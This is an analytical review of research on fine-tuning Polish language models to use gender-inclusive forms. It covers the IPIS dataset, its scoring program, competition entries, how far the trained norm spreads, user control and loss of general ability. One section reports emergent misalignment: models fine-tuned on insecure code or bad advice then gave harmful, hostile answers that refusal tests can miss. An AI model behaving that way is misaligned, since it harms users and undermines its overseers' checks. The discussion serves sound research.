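- He trained for two epochs instead of three.
- He stored the frozen weights in 4 bits.
- He kept the saved copy with the lowest penalty on the development examples, while Wróblewska and Żuk mention tracking that penalty but not choosing a copy by it.
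- He tested on half of the IPIS test set, while the Bielik scores appear to come from all of it.

The last of these could change a score by about a point, but hardly by 20. The training settings are a more likely cause of the 4 to 12 point drop in the other six models, since all of them shared those settings, but they do not explain why Bielik-11B lost 23 points.

Something may have gone wrong with Bielik-11B in particular. Wróblewska and Żuk say that the language of the prompt makes no significant difference, but Bielik-11B scored 15 points higher with the English prompt than with the Polish one. For the other models, the gap was never much more than 5 points. Almost all of Bielik's loss with the Polish prompt was in precision, which fell from 63.93% to 29.24%, while recall fell only from 56.26% to 50.32%. In a text that needs 100 changes, the model would make about 122 wrong changes with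 the Polish prompt and 32 without it.

A model would produce this pattern if it changed too many masculine nouns. It would also do so if it rewrote most texts properly but sometimes kept writing past the end, for instance by repeating some of its instructions, because the scoring program penalizes every extra word. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show which happened, and would take far less work than training the model again.

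To find out whether the prompt helps or harms, a developer would have to train Bielik-11B and Qwen3-8B with and without it, under identical settings and more than once each. Majczyk recommends part of this, trying his approach on Bielik-11B. Until then, leaving the prompt out looks like the better default for a developer who wants the norm in the weights, because all seven models did better without it in the only direct comparisons.

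## Testing whether the model follows the norm when asked

The proofreading test has 5,278 Polish texts. A model receives each one with a request to make it inclusive, and a program compares the result with an expert's version. The guidelines often allow several inclusive versions of a sentence, so the program has to treat them as equivalent before it can count mistakes.

### Scoring a sentence about the Oscars

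Wróblewska and Żuk explain the scoring with this sentence:

> Tegoroczni laureaci Oscarów pozowali na czerwonym dywanie.

In English: "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet." The Polish words for "this year's", "winners" and "posed" are all masculine. The paper lists eight acceptable inclusive versions. The longest writes everything out:

> Tegoroczni laureaci i tegoroczne laureatki Oscarów pozowali i pozowały na czerwonym dywanie.

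The shortest uses asterisks:

> Tegoroczn\*i/e laurea\*ci/tki Oscarów pozowa\*li/ły na czerwonym dywanie.

The program processes the model's text and the expert's text in the same way:

1. It expands every form with a star or slash into the full masculine and feminine words.
2. It puts all words in lower case.
3. It deletes punctuation and conjunctions, such as *i* (and).
4. It compares the remaining words of the two texts, ignoring their order.

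Both versions above become the same ten words: *tegoroczni, tegoroczne, laureaci, laureatki, oscarów, pozowali, pozowały, na, czerwonym, dywanie*.

A model that returned the original sentence would get seven of the ten words right, an accuracy of 70%. But it would miss all three feminine words that the task is about, so its F1 would be zero. Judging from the published scores, such words make up only about 3.5% of the whole test set. A program that copied every text unchanged would therefore have an accuracy of about 96%. This is how Bielik-11B can have an accuracy of 97.37% after training but an F1 of only 59.85.

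The comparison is very literal. In one printing of the example, the source has the spelling *Oskarów* and the reference has *Oscarów*. A model that copied the word faithfully would be scored as missing one word and adding another. This is probably a slip in the paper, but similar slips in the test data would lower the scores of models that copy words correctly.

### Results for the seven models

Before training, none of the seven models reached an F1 of 4. After training, all of them scored above 43.

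| Model | Request only | With guidelines | With worked examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 43.29 |
| Llama-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 48.04 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 | 1.95 | 1.14 | 52.66 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 53.04 |
| Bielik-7B | 0.44 | 0.57 | – | 53.49 |
| PLLuM-12B | 1.31 | 3.64 | 2.43 | 58.62 |
| Bielik-11B | 0.42 | 2.86 | 2.42 | 59.85 |

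The guidelines column gives the better score from the Polish and English system prompts. The examples column gives the best score from using examples alone, with the Polish system prompt, or with the English one. Bielik-7B has no score in the examples column because the examples did not fit into its context.

For Bielik-11B, a few worked examples raised the F1 from 0.42 to 1.76. The Polish guidelines alone raised it to 2.51, and the English ones to 2.86. Combining the examples with the guidelines worked slightly worse. Training raised the F1 far more, to 59.85 without any guidelines.

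After training, the three larger models averaged 57.04 and the four smaller ones averaged 49.46. But size can't be decisive, because Majczyk later reached 60.39 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

PLLuM-12B was the best of the untuned models. According to Wróblewska, IPIS is built on a corpus that annotators prepared within the PLLuM project, so PLLuM-12B may already have been trained on some of this material. But Llama-PLLuM-8B came from the same project and scored only 0.20 without guidelines, so earlier exposure is at most part of the explanation.

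The training and test texts may also overlap. If one of a text's two accepted versions went into the training set and the other into the test set, a model could score well partly by remembering the text. Neither *IPIS*, the dataset's card, nor the papers explain how the team prevented this. The record about the piano jury is reassuring, because its source label ends in "dev" and it is also in the development set of IPIS. The team seems to have kept an older corpus's division into training, development and test texts, at least for that source.

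### What a recall of 56% means for a text

Bielik-11B's recall of 56.26% means that it misses about 44% of the needed changes. The program counts individual words rather than whole expressions, so in the Oscar sentence, a model that wrote *tegoroczne* and *laureatki* but not *pozowały* would have a recall of 67% even though the sentence would be ungrammatical.

The proportion of fully correct texts may be much lower than the recall. If a text needs three added words and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.56, independently of the others, it would get all three right in only 18% of such texts. The true figure should be higher, because a model that changes a noun will probably also change its verb. Neither Wróblewska and Żuk nor Majczyk reports the proportion of fully correct texts, although it is the most useful number for someone who wants a finished document.

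A text with only some of the changes can also mislead. If a set of rules mentions *pracowni\*cy/czki* (workers of both sexes) in one paragraph and *pracownicy* in the next, a reader might conclude that the second paragraph applies only to men. The original text is less likely to give that impression because it uses the masculine for everyone throughout. The user therefore has to read the whole text to find the masculine nouns that the model missed. Wrong additions are easier to find when they contain a star.

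Running the model again may give a different result. When Majczyk ran each trained model three times, only about three-quarters of the texts came out identical.

### The three competition entries

The organisers of the 2025 competition received three entries for proofreading and ranked them by F1 on 2,639 of the test texts.

| Rank | Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
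| 1 | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.50 | 56.77 | 60.39 | 95.76 | 98.07 |
| 2 | plT5-base, trained | 53.83 | 5.49 | 9.96 | 69.09 | 78.88 |
| 3 | Bielik-11B v2.6, prompted | 8.43 | 7.51 | 7.94 | 88.34 | 94.21 |

Majczyk won the competition with Qwen3-8B, which he had trained on IPIS. Paszkowska came second with a much smaller Polish model of about 280 million parameters. She also trained on IPIS, but wrote her own instruction, which tells the model to look for clues about whom a noun refers to, such as a name, a pronoun or the word "everyone". She reports a recall of 15.49%, while the competition overview gives 5.49%. Only the second figure is consistent with her F1.

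Her model scored 2.7 times as high as the best untuned model, and she takes this as support for her instruction. But she trained only one model and had no version without the instruction to compare it with, so training on IPIS alone could account for the whole gain.

Wróbel used a newer version of Bielik-11B without training it, and prompted it with an adapted form of the guidelines with examples. The model had to identify the words that needed changing before it wrote the new text. It also had to answer in JSON, a format with labelled fields, so that a program could extract the rewritten text and ignore any comments.

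The second entry's chrF of 78.88 is below the untuned baseline's 84.72, although Wróblewska says that all three entries beat the baseline on every measure except recall. Her baseline also uses Bielik-11B's F1 of 2.86, even though PLLuM-12B had reached 3.64. Neither point affects the ranking, but the low chrF is a clue to what went wrong with the second entry.

### Why the untuned scores are so low

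An F1 near zero suggests that the untuned models had learned almost nothing about inclusive Polish. Wróblewska and Żuk find this unsurprising, since the models were trained on standard Polish. But the models' outputs also overlapped little with the reference texts. With the request alone, Bielik-11B had a BLEU of 39.12, while copying the source would probably score about 90, so the model must have changed, removed or added a lot of text that had nothing to do with gender.

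How much this lowered the F1 depends on which words count as mistakes, and none of the papers gives the exact formulas. Recall cannot cover only the needed changes, though that is the simplest reading, because the competition results would then contradict each other. The needed changes would be about 3.4% of all words based on the winner's scores but 26% based on the second entry's, although both models rewrote the same texts.

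The numbers make sense if every word missing from the reference lowers recall and every extra word lowers precision. For each 100 words in the reference, let $T$ be the number of needed new words that the model wrote, $M$ the number of reference words missing from its text, and $E$ the number of extra words. Precision $P$, recall $R$ and accuracy $A$ are then

$$P=\frac{T}{T+E},\qquad R=\frac{T}{T+M},\qquad A=\frac{100-M}{100+E}.$$

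Since the papers report $P$, $R$ and $A$, these equations can be solved for the three unknown counts. The results are estimates, not published figures:

| Model | Needed new words written ($T$) | Reference words missing ($M$) | Extra words ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B, request only | 0.2 | 33 | 61 |
| Bielik-11B, English guidelines | 0.9 | 6 | 56 |
| Bielik-11B v2.6, competition prompt | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
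| plT5-base, trained | 1.5 | 25 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Bielik-11B, trained | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The chrF scores are a check because they were calculated separately. The usual chrF formula, which penalises missing text more than extra text, gives 79 for plT5-base and 86 for Bielik-11B with the English guidelines when applied to these word counts. The reported scores are 78.9 and 84.7.

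Given only the request, without the system prompt, Bielik-11B apparently left out a third of the reference words and wrote many others instead. It may have done a reasonable job of a different task, since the ban on paraphrasing is in the system prompt, and some of the requests ask for a text without harmful or excluding content and don't mention gender.

With the English guidelines, the model kept about 94% of the reference words but added 56 extra words for every 100. It may have written out the text and then explained its changes, as chat models often do. The scoring program would have counted every word of that explanation as a wrong change, so the precision of 1.6% doesn't mean that nearly all of the model's inclusive forms were wrong. The model seems to have written about a quarter of the needed words, 0.9 out of roughly 3.5 per 100.

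Cleaning up the output would not have closed the gap to the trained model. If someone had removed all the extra words and restored all the lost ones, precision would have risen to 100% and recall to about 26%, for an F1 of 41. That is far above the original 2.86 but well below the trained model's 59.85.

Wróbel's entry suggests that the untuned model did have trouble with the norm. His JSON format seems to have prevented extra text, since his BLEU was 88.34, compared with about 56 for the older Bielik-11B with guidelines. Yet his F1 was only 7.94, and the estimates suggest that his model wrote about one in eight of the needed words.

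Some of that may be due to his prompt. His published prompt for translation, which his proofreading prompt probably resembled, gives *student\*i/ki* as the inclusive form of "students". This expands to *studenti*, which is not a Polish word (the masculine plural is *studenci*). A model that followed such an example would omit a correct word and add a wrong one. A better prompt might have scored higher, so 7.94 is a poor guide to the best score that prompting could achieve, even with this model.

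The estimates also suggest that missing output explains part of the second entry's low recall. Paszkowska interprets her high precision and low recall as caution, meaning that the model makes few changes but usually gets them right. But her model's output lacked a quarter of the reference words. She had limited sequences to 256 tokens, too few for the longest texts, and Wróblewska reports that the system produced no output for several inputs. If the needed changes were spread evenly over the texts, her model made more than half of those in the parts it did rewrite, about the same share as the winner. A 280-million-parameter model may therefore be able to learn much of this task, and processing long texts in pieces would be a simple way to test this.

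### What the score leaves out

The program ignores word order, so it misses some serious grammatical errors. For example, *Tegoroczne laureaci i tegoroczni laureatki* pairs each adjective with the wrong noun, but it would get full marks because it contains the same words as the correct version. BLEU would drop a little, since it compares sequences of words, but the ranking depends on F1.

Deleting the conjunctions has a similar effect. A model could write *laureaci lub laureatki* (male or female winners) instead of *laureaci i laureatki* (male and female winners) without lowering its score. The difference hardly matters in a text about the Oscars, but the test also contains legal texts, where "or" instead of "and" can change who has a right.

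The guidelines call for forms that suit the genre, and the program does not check this either. For example, the guidelines forbid asterisks in speeches because nobody can pronounce them, but a model that filled the transcript of a parliamentary debate with asterisks would get the same score as one that wrote out both nouns.

In other cases, the program marks a valid answer as wrong. For a legal text, the guidelines allow both *uczestni\*cy/czki spotkania* (participants in the meeting) and *osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu* (people taking part in the meeting). After processing, the two phrases have no words in common, because even the word for "meeting" has a different ending. If the expert chose one phrase and the model the other, every word would count as a mistake. If the test set contains both versions of a text as separate examples, as the card's description suggests, no single answer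 could match both, so even a perfect editor would score below 100.

BLEU and chrF do not fill these gaps. Wróbel's entry had a chrF of 94.21 but a precision of only 8.43%. However, Wróblewska and Żuk conclude from scores above 90 that the rewritten texts contain few typos and grammatical errors, and Wróblewska calls the rewritings "consistent, correct, and fluent".

Amrhein and colleagues asked readers to judge the results for German, but none of the Polish proofreading studies did this. Readers could assess whether each text is grammatical, keeps its original meaning, and uses forms that suit the occasion. Having readers judge even 200 texts would show whether an F1 of 60 corresponds to a useful draft or to one that an editor would rather redo from scratch.

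### Newer models and other languages

The models in these tests came out between 2022 and 2025, and none has more than 12 billion parameters. The competition's rules also excluded stronger models, since entrants could not use closed ones or paste IPIS training or development examples into systems such as ChatGPT or Claude for any purpose. The results therefore support training over prompting only for small open models of that period.

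A large current model would probably do much better with the same guidelines, since it should be able to follow a page of rules with examples and return the text without comments. It might even beat the trained models, but the IPIS papers and the competition include no score to confirm this.

Tests in other languages are a weak substitute for tests in Polish. Researchers have built test sets for inclusive or neutral wording in German, Italian and Spanish, but several of these involve translation from English, so the model writes new text and doesn't have to leave existing text unchanged. A model can also learn from plenty of inclusive German text on the web, whereas the Polish asterisk notation is new. A model that needs only a short prompt in German might therefore still need the full rules, or training, in Polish.

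A developer could test a current model on Polish in an afternoon, because the organisers released the reference answers for the final test after the competition. The developer would only need to give the model those 2,639 texts with the guidelines, a few correct examples and an output format that separates the text from any comments. A program that copies each text unchanged should serve as a second baseline, to show how much of a model's accuracy, BLEU and chrF could come from leaving the text as it is.

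Newer models may also have seen the public answers in training, so the developer should add some recent texts, such as job advertisements and school letters, and have two experts correct each one independently. Scoring one expert's version against the other's would provide the human benchmark that the published results lack.

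## How far the change spreads beyond the trained task

The IPIS scores measure how well a model uses gender-inclusive language when asked to. Wróblewska and Żuk also expect their approach to produce models that "consistently generate gender-inclusive language", which would include using it in a job advertisement without being asked. They did not test whether the models do this by default.

A model could learn from the training examples to write inclusively always or only when asked. Both behaviors produce the same answers to requests for inclusive text, so training on such requests cannot distinguish between them. The second is the smaller change, because the starting models already write letters and summaries in the generic masculine and could go on doing so. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe this as a general weakness of training on demonstrations, which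 can leave open how the model should behave in other situations.

### A test with ordinary requests

To find out which habit a model has learned, a developer could collect a few hundred Polish requests that mention neither gender nor inclusivity. The requests might be for a job advertisement for a maths teacher, a letter to parents about a school trip, a story about a surgeon or a summary of a news item about striking nurses. The fine-tuned and untuned models would both answer them. Experts would then mark each reference to a mixed group or an unknown person in the answers, and count how many of these references use an inclusive form.

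Some inclusive forms are already common, especially in job advertisements, so the tuned model's answers need to be compared with the untuned model's. A third set of answers, from the untuned model with the guidelines in its system prompt, would show whether training achieves more than the guidelines alone.

The wording of the requests also matters, because a model may simply repeat a masculine noun from the request, such as *nauczyciela* in *Napisz ogłoszenie o pracę dla nauczyciela matematyki* ("Write a job advertisement for a maths teacher"). Some requests should therefore avoid such nouns, for instance by saying that a school needs someone to teach maths. Summaries need a separate score, because there is some reason to keep the original article's nouns.

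A test of 200 requests would be enough to tell whether the model uses inclusive forms by default or only occasionally. If 30% of the answers used them throughout, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

### PALMS: 80 questions and answers

The first strong evidence that a small set of examples can change a language model's default behavior came from OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

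Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the models should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They drew on US and international human rights law for these positions and did not present them as universal.

They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were about broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", covered topics on which the models had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long. An earlier set, written by one of the researchers, had produced worse output. In training, each question token counted a tenth as much as an answer token.

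Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies of the models on a control set of 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to test whether good prose alone would improve the models. These passages were similar in length to the 80 answers but had no chosen stance. An automatic toxicity score fell somewhat in the control models and further in the models trained on the answers.

For the main test, every model answered 40 new questions three times each. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The questions did not mention the positions, so the ratings measured what the models did by default. Ratings rose most in the largest models. These are the averages for the 175-billion-parameter model:

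| Topic | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

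When asked who the most beautiful person is, the original model described an old man with grandchildren and no wife, while the trained model answered that it depends on whom you ask.

Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so the models did not just repeat what they had seen. But the gain was largest on human characteristics, where the training questions about beauty and likeability came closest to the test. The two smallest gains were on sexual activity and terrorism, which none of the five targeted training questions printed in the paper covers. Similar training examples may therefore have mattered more than the overall result suggests, although each average in the table is based on only 15 answers.

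PALMS only partly supports the hope behind IPIS. Its rated questions had the same format as its training questions, so it shows the new behaviour spreading across topics but not across kinds of task. An IPIS model would have to apply the norm it learned in proofreading to letters and stories. Solaiman and Dennison also suspect that their models drew on pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour, and they warn that the method may work less well for contexts that are rare in that text. That warning applies to inclusive Polish, which is rare in pretraining text.

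The training also had effects that nobody had written into the examples. The researchers had each model complete phrases such as "People would describe him as" 800 times, and recorded the most common descriptive word. In the largest model, the top word for a man changed from "hero" to "computer", and the top word for Muslims from "brotherhood" to "heterosexual". In two of the smaller models, the top words for Muslims became "Isil" and "terrorism". A single top word is a crude measure and can change by chance. Still, the examples were meant to reduce prejudice, and scores on most tests of general ability barely changed, so a developer looking only at the examples and those scores would have had no reason to expect these effects.

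### Which training stage sets the default

The GPT-3 models in PALMS had no earlier instruction tuning, but a developer now usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured which of these stages sets a model's stance on contested subjects.

Researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters and, at intervals, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Its classifications matched human judgement in 92% of a sample.

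Supervised fine-tuning on two datasets that were not made to teach values still changed a model's answers about immigration. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 38 points and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of general tasks, left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

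Something similar has presumably happened with Polish grammar. If most of Bielik-11B's earlier instruction examples use the generic masculine, they unintentionally reinforced it as the default. IPIS is far smaller than that earlier set of examples.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in values. But one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points.

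Direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers that took opposite sides strongly reinforced a stance the model already tended to take, but moved it only partway towards one it rarely took. A developer who paired inclusive letters with masculine ones might get the same partial result from a model that almost never writes inclusive letters. It would make sense to teach the model to write such letters by supervised fine-tuning first.

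Further training can also remove a norm. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour while leaving general ability intact. A company that tuned an IPIS model on its own letters in standard Polish might remove the norm without noticing.

### Inclusive wording that nobody requested

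Some models already tend to use inclusive wording in English without being asked. In *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Nemo revise sentences from personal web pages.

The researchers made three versions of each of the 527 sentences by varying its role noun, for example between *firefighter*, *fireman* and *firewoman*. They introduced the writer in nine ways, such as "My friend is writing her 'About Me' page" or "My friend who is a woman is writing an 'About Me' page". Each model therefore received 14,229 requests, none of which asked for inclusive language.

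All four models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with neutral wording. This tendency depended heavily on small cues. Stating the friend's gender outright, rather than implying it with a pronoun, multiplied the odds of a revision by about 17 for GPT-4o and about three to four for the others, according to the paper's regression coefficients. The models also gave conflicting reasons for their revisions. Words such as "inclusive" appeared in 29% of their justifications for removing a gendered noun, but when they removed a neutral noun, they more often wrote that the new wording was natural or standard.

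An earlier study, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, measured the effect of drawing attention to wording. For each sentence, the researchers compared the probability of a neutral noun with that of its gendered alternatives:

$$p(\text{neutral share}) = \frac{p(\text{neutral})}{p(\text{neutral}) + p(\text{masculine}) + p(\text{feminine})}$$

In most of the GPT and Llama models, this share rose when the prompt asked for the "best" word or listed the alternatives, even though neither cue mentions inclusivity. A proofreading request also draws attention to wording, so a model's proofreading score probably overstates how inclusive its ordinary letters would be.

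When models in the 2024 study were asked for "correct" or "natural" language, their choices mostly resembled those they made when told to follow conservative views about language. If a Polish user asks a model to correct the grammar of a letter, the model could treat "correct" as a reason to restore masculine forms. The ordinary requests in the test should include some like this.

Two of the four models in the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, were also starting models for IPIS training. Before that training, they scored close to zero on Polish proofreading. Their default behavior in English helped little in Polish, so developers cannot assume that a default in one language holds in another.

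### Training on examples or on reasons

A developer may be able to make a norm spread further by including the reason for it in the training answers. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with a deliberately trivial rule, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on maths problems, then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions.

| Training answers (all to maths problems) | Boxed answers to other questions |
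|---|---|
| Boxed answer only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answer and an irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed answer and a sentence stating the rule | 94.5% |
| As above, but with no penalty on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

IPIS most resembles the first row, since its answers contain inclusive forms but never state the rule. If the norm spread as little as the box did, a model trained on IPIS would write few letters in inclusive language. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because the IPIS texts come from laws, news and debates, while the boxed answers all came from maths.

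The irrelevant sentence in the second row makes the result harder to interpret. It only described the question as one of a larger set, yet it increased boxing sixfold. Other irrelevant sentences led to rates of 21.5% or more. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. The model may have learned to write the sentence in every answer, and the sentence may then have made a box more likely regardless of its content. The rule itself still worked best, but understanding a reason may account for less of the spread than the last two rows suggest.

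Their experiment on animal welfare tested something closer to a social norm. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about food, clothing, pest control and pets. Some answers explained why animal suffering matters, while others gave similar recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the explanations showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts, including role-play and creative writing. It answered coding and factual questions normally, without bringing up animals. A developer of inclusive Polish would also want the norm to spread widely without affecting answers where it isn't relevant.

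Anthropic reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient for Claude, that teaching the underlying principles could work better, and that combining the two worked best. A related method trains the model on documents explaining its intended values before training it on demonstrations. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, this improved behaviour even in situations the training had not covered.

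These projects taught ethical principles, and the results may differ for a rule about word endings. For Polish, a developer could add texts that explain when and why to use inclusive forms, or add a few hundred ordinary letters and advertisements that follow the norm. The second option is more direct and may be enough. The developer could check whether the explanations help by training one model on each addition and a third on both, then testing all three on kinds of text absent from the training data.

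### Where the norm does not belong

A model that extends the norm to new tasks may also apply it to nouns that should not change. In a report on the Polish men's handball team, for example, writing *zawodni\*cy/czki* (players) instead of the masculine *zawodnicy* would wrongly imply that women had played.

The IPIS guidelines do not call for that change, and a model trained on IPIS may have learned to leave such nouns unchanged when proofreading. But a proofreading model can copy the noun from the original text. When the model writes a new report, it has to choose the noun at every mention, so it may still make the change there even if it doesn't when proofreading.

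Czajka's translation model sometimes overused inclusive markers, but it also gave only the masculine form in some cases where it should have used an inclusive one. Czajka lists *ochrona konsumentów* (consumer protection) as an error because it should have been *ochrona konsument\*ów/ek*, but he counts that inclusive phrase as overuse in another sentence.

The overuse there is a matter of style, since consumers do include women. Adding women to a men's team is a factual error, and a test should count the two kinds of overuse separately. Useful test items would come in pairs, such as the same request about a men's team and about a mixed team. Other items could involve monks, a quotation that has to stay exact, or a woman who calls herself *dyrektor*.

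### Changes with no visible link to the examples

Fine-tuning can also affect answers that seem unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions about subjects such as power and social views, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later research that found the same effect after training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The effect occurred in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A rank-1 LoRA was enough to cause it, so using LoRA would not have protected the IPIS models.

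A test of refusals may miss the effect, because an affected model can still refuse a directly harmful request. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, so a short list of questions could also miss it.

A follow-up experiment by Betley and colleagues is more relevant to inclusive Polish because it did not involve harmful advice. They trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if the 19th century were the present, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. This is probably because old bird names occur mostly in old texts, so training on the names also made other features of those texts more likely.

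Inclusive forms also have political associations. In the 2024 study by Watson and colleagues, all nine models used neutral English nouns more often when told to sound progressive than when told to sound conservative. If Polish models have learned a similar link, training them on *nauczyciel\*ka* might also shift their answers on abortion or immigration. Much of IPIS comes from treaties and institutional rules, so a model trained on it might also start writing letters that sound like regulations.

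Two features of the training data suggest that these effects will be small. A proofreading answer mostly copies its source, which leaves little room for a new tone or opinion. The user also asks for the unusual forms, which explains why they appear in the answer. Betley and colleagues found that such an explanation matters. Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for that code for a computer security class.

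But the same explanation may stop the norm from spreading to ordinary letters. A developer who adds inclusive letters that nobody requested to the training data would both strengthen the default and remove the explanation. The better that training works, the more reason the developer has to check for other changes.

Neither Wróblewska and Żuk nor the competition's entrants tested IPIS models for such changes. Researchers could do so by translating the 550 questions from *Value Drifts* into Polish and comparing the models' answers before and after training. A control model, trained on the same texts but with ordinary spelling corrections as the target outputs, would show whether any shift came from the inclusive forms or from the legal prose.

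Unplanned spread can also be beneficial. Bartl and Leavy report fewer harmful completions for prompts about LGBTQ+ people after fine-tuning on gender-neutral English.

### Whether a user can switch the norm off

Some users will want standard Polish even from a model that is inclusive by default. A novelist may need dialogue set in the 1950s, and other users may dislike the new forms. Czajka argues that such systems should respect these preferences and give people transparent control over how inclusive the text is and in what style.

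The starting models can follow instructions about style, and the trained ones probably still can. But the papers quote no IPIS request for standard Polish, so the training may not have included any examples of switching back to it. A strong default toward inclusive language could override an instruction to use standard Polish, especially late in a long text.

To test this, a developer could repeat the ordinary requests with an added instruction to use standard Polish and the generic masculine. Let $D$ be the trained model's rate of inclusive forms without the instruction, $D_{\text{off}}$ its rate with the instruction, and $U_{\text{off}}$ the untuned model's rate with the same instruction. The share of the default that the user can switch off is then

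$$S = \frac{D - D_{\text{off}}}{D - U_{\text{off}}}.$$

If the three rates were 60%, 12% and 2%, $S$ would be 48/58, or about 0.83. A score of 1 would mean the instruction works as well as it did before training. The score means little if $D$ is close to $U_{\text{off}}$, because the model then has hardly any default to switch off.

The test should also check whether the instruction still works several messages later, and whether it works in the system prompt as well as in the user's message. Partial preferences are harder. A user might want full pairs instead of asterisks, or a woman might want to keep the title *dyrektor* in an otherwise inclusive text, so that the model would have to follow the norm for everyone except her.

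With LoRA, the developer can also keep the added matrices in a separate file. Leaving them out restores the released model exactly, so a service could offer an inclusive mode and a standard one. This would suit the novelist but would not help the *dyrektor*, because the standard mode turns the norm off for the whole text.

For the model to respect a user's stated language preference, the training set would need examples of it doing so. It would also need requests that state no preference, paired with inclusive answers, or the model might learn to use inclusive forms only when someone asks for them.

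## What the training costs in general ability

Training a model to write *nauczyciel\*ka* may make it worse at other tasks, such as answering questions or summarising a report. Wróblewska and Żuk did not check this. They planned to run their models on public leaderboards, which compare general abilities, but no results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

Wróblewska and Żuk trained separate copies of each model for proofreading and translation, and tested each copy only on its own task. Their translation scores are the nearest evidence on forgetting, the loss of an ability that a model had before fine-tuning, but they do not quite test it because they come from copies trained to translate. Testing the proofreading copies on translation would have shown whether teaching the norm harms a different skill.

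### Translation before and after training

The table gives BLEU scores for requests written in Polish, without a system prompt.

| Model | Polish to English, before → after | English to Polish, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 24.7 → 29.5 | 26.8 → 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.0 → 10.4 | 7.0 → 26.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 53.7 → 10.8 | 23.8 → 26.4 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 42.9 → 42.8 | 31.1 → 37.7 |
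| Bielik-7B | 39.0 → 49.1 | 28.1 → 34.6 |
| PLLuM-12B | 43.5 → 55.0 | 32.1 → 27.5 |
| Bielik-11B | 47.6 → 55.2 | 41.5 → 34.3 |

Most scores rose, but the two Mistral models lost at least three-quarters of their score for translation into English. Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B got better at translating into English and worse at translating into Polish.

Wróblewska and Żuk attribute weak translation results to too few examples and the narrow patterns they teach. This explanation does not easily account for the Mistral models' losses, because the test passages seem to come from the same EU documents as the training passages. Even a model that had learned only to translate EU treaties should have done well on them.

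### Bad translations or the wrong length?

Wróblewska and Żuk do not print any of the failed translations, but the scores contain a clue. Suppose a model translates as well as before and then keeps writing, until its text is $L$ times as long as it should be. If the extra words match nothing in the reference, BLEU falls in proportion to the length. chrF falls more slowly, because it gives more weight to how much of the reference the model has covered:

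$$\text{BLEU}_{\text{after}} = \frac{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}}}{L}, \qquad \text{chrF}_{\text{after}} = \text{chrF}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{5}{4+L}.$$

The chrF scores give an estimate of $L$, which then predicts the BLEU score. These are the results for translation into English:

| Model and language of the request | chrF, before → after | Estimated $L$ | Predicted BLEU | Reported BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
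| Mistral-Nemo, Polish | 75.35 → 39.89 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo, English | 75.78 → 49.01 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Polish | 68.02 → 39.85 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, English | 69.81 → 44.39 | 3.9 | 11.0 | 12.9 |

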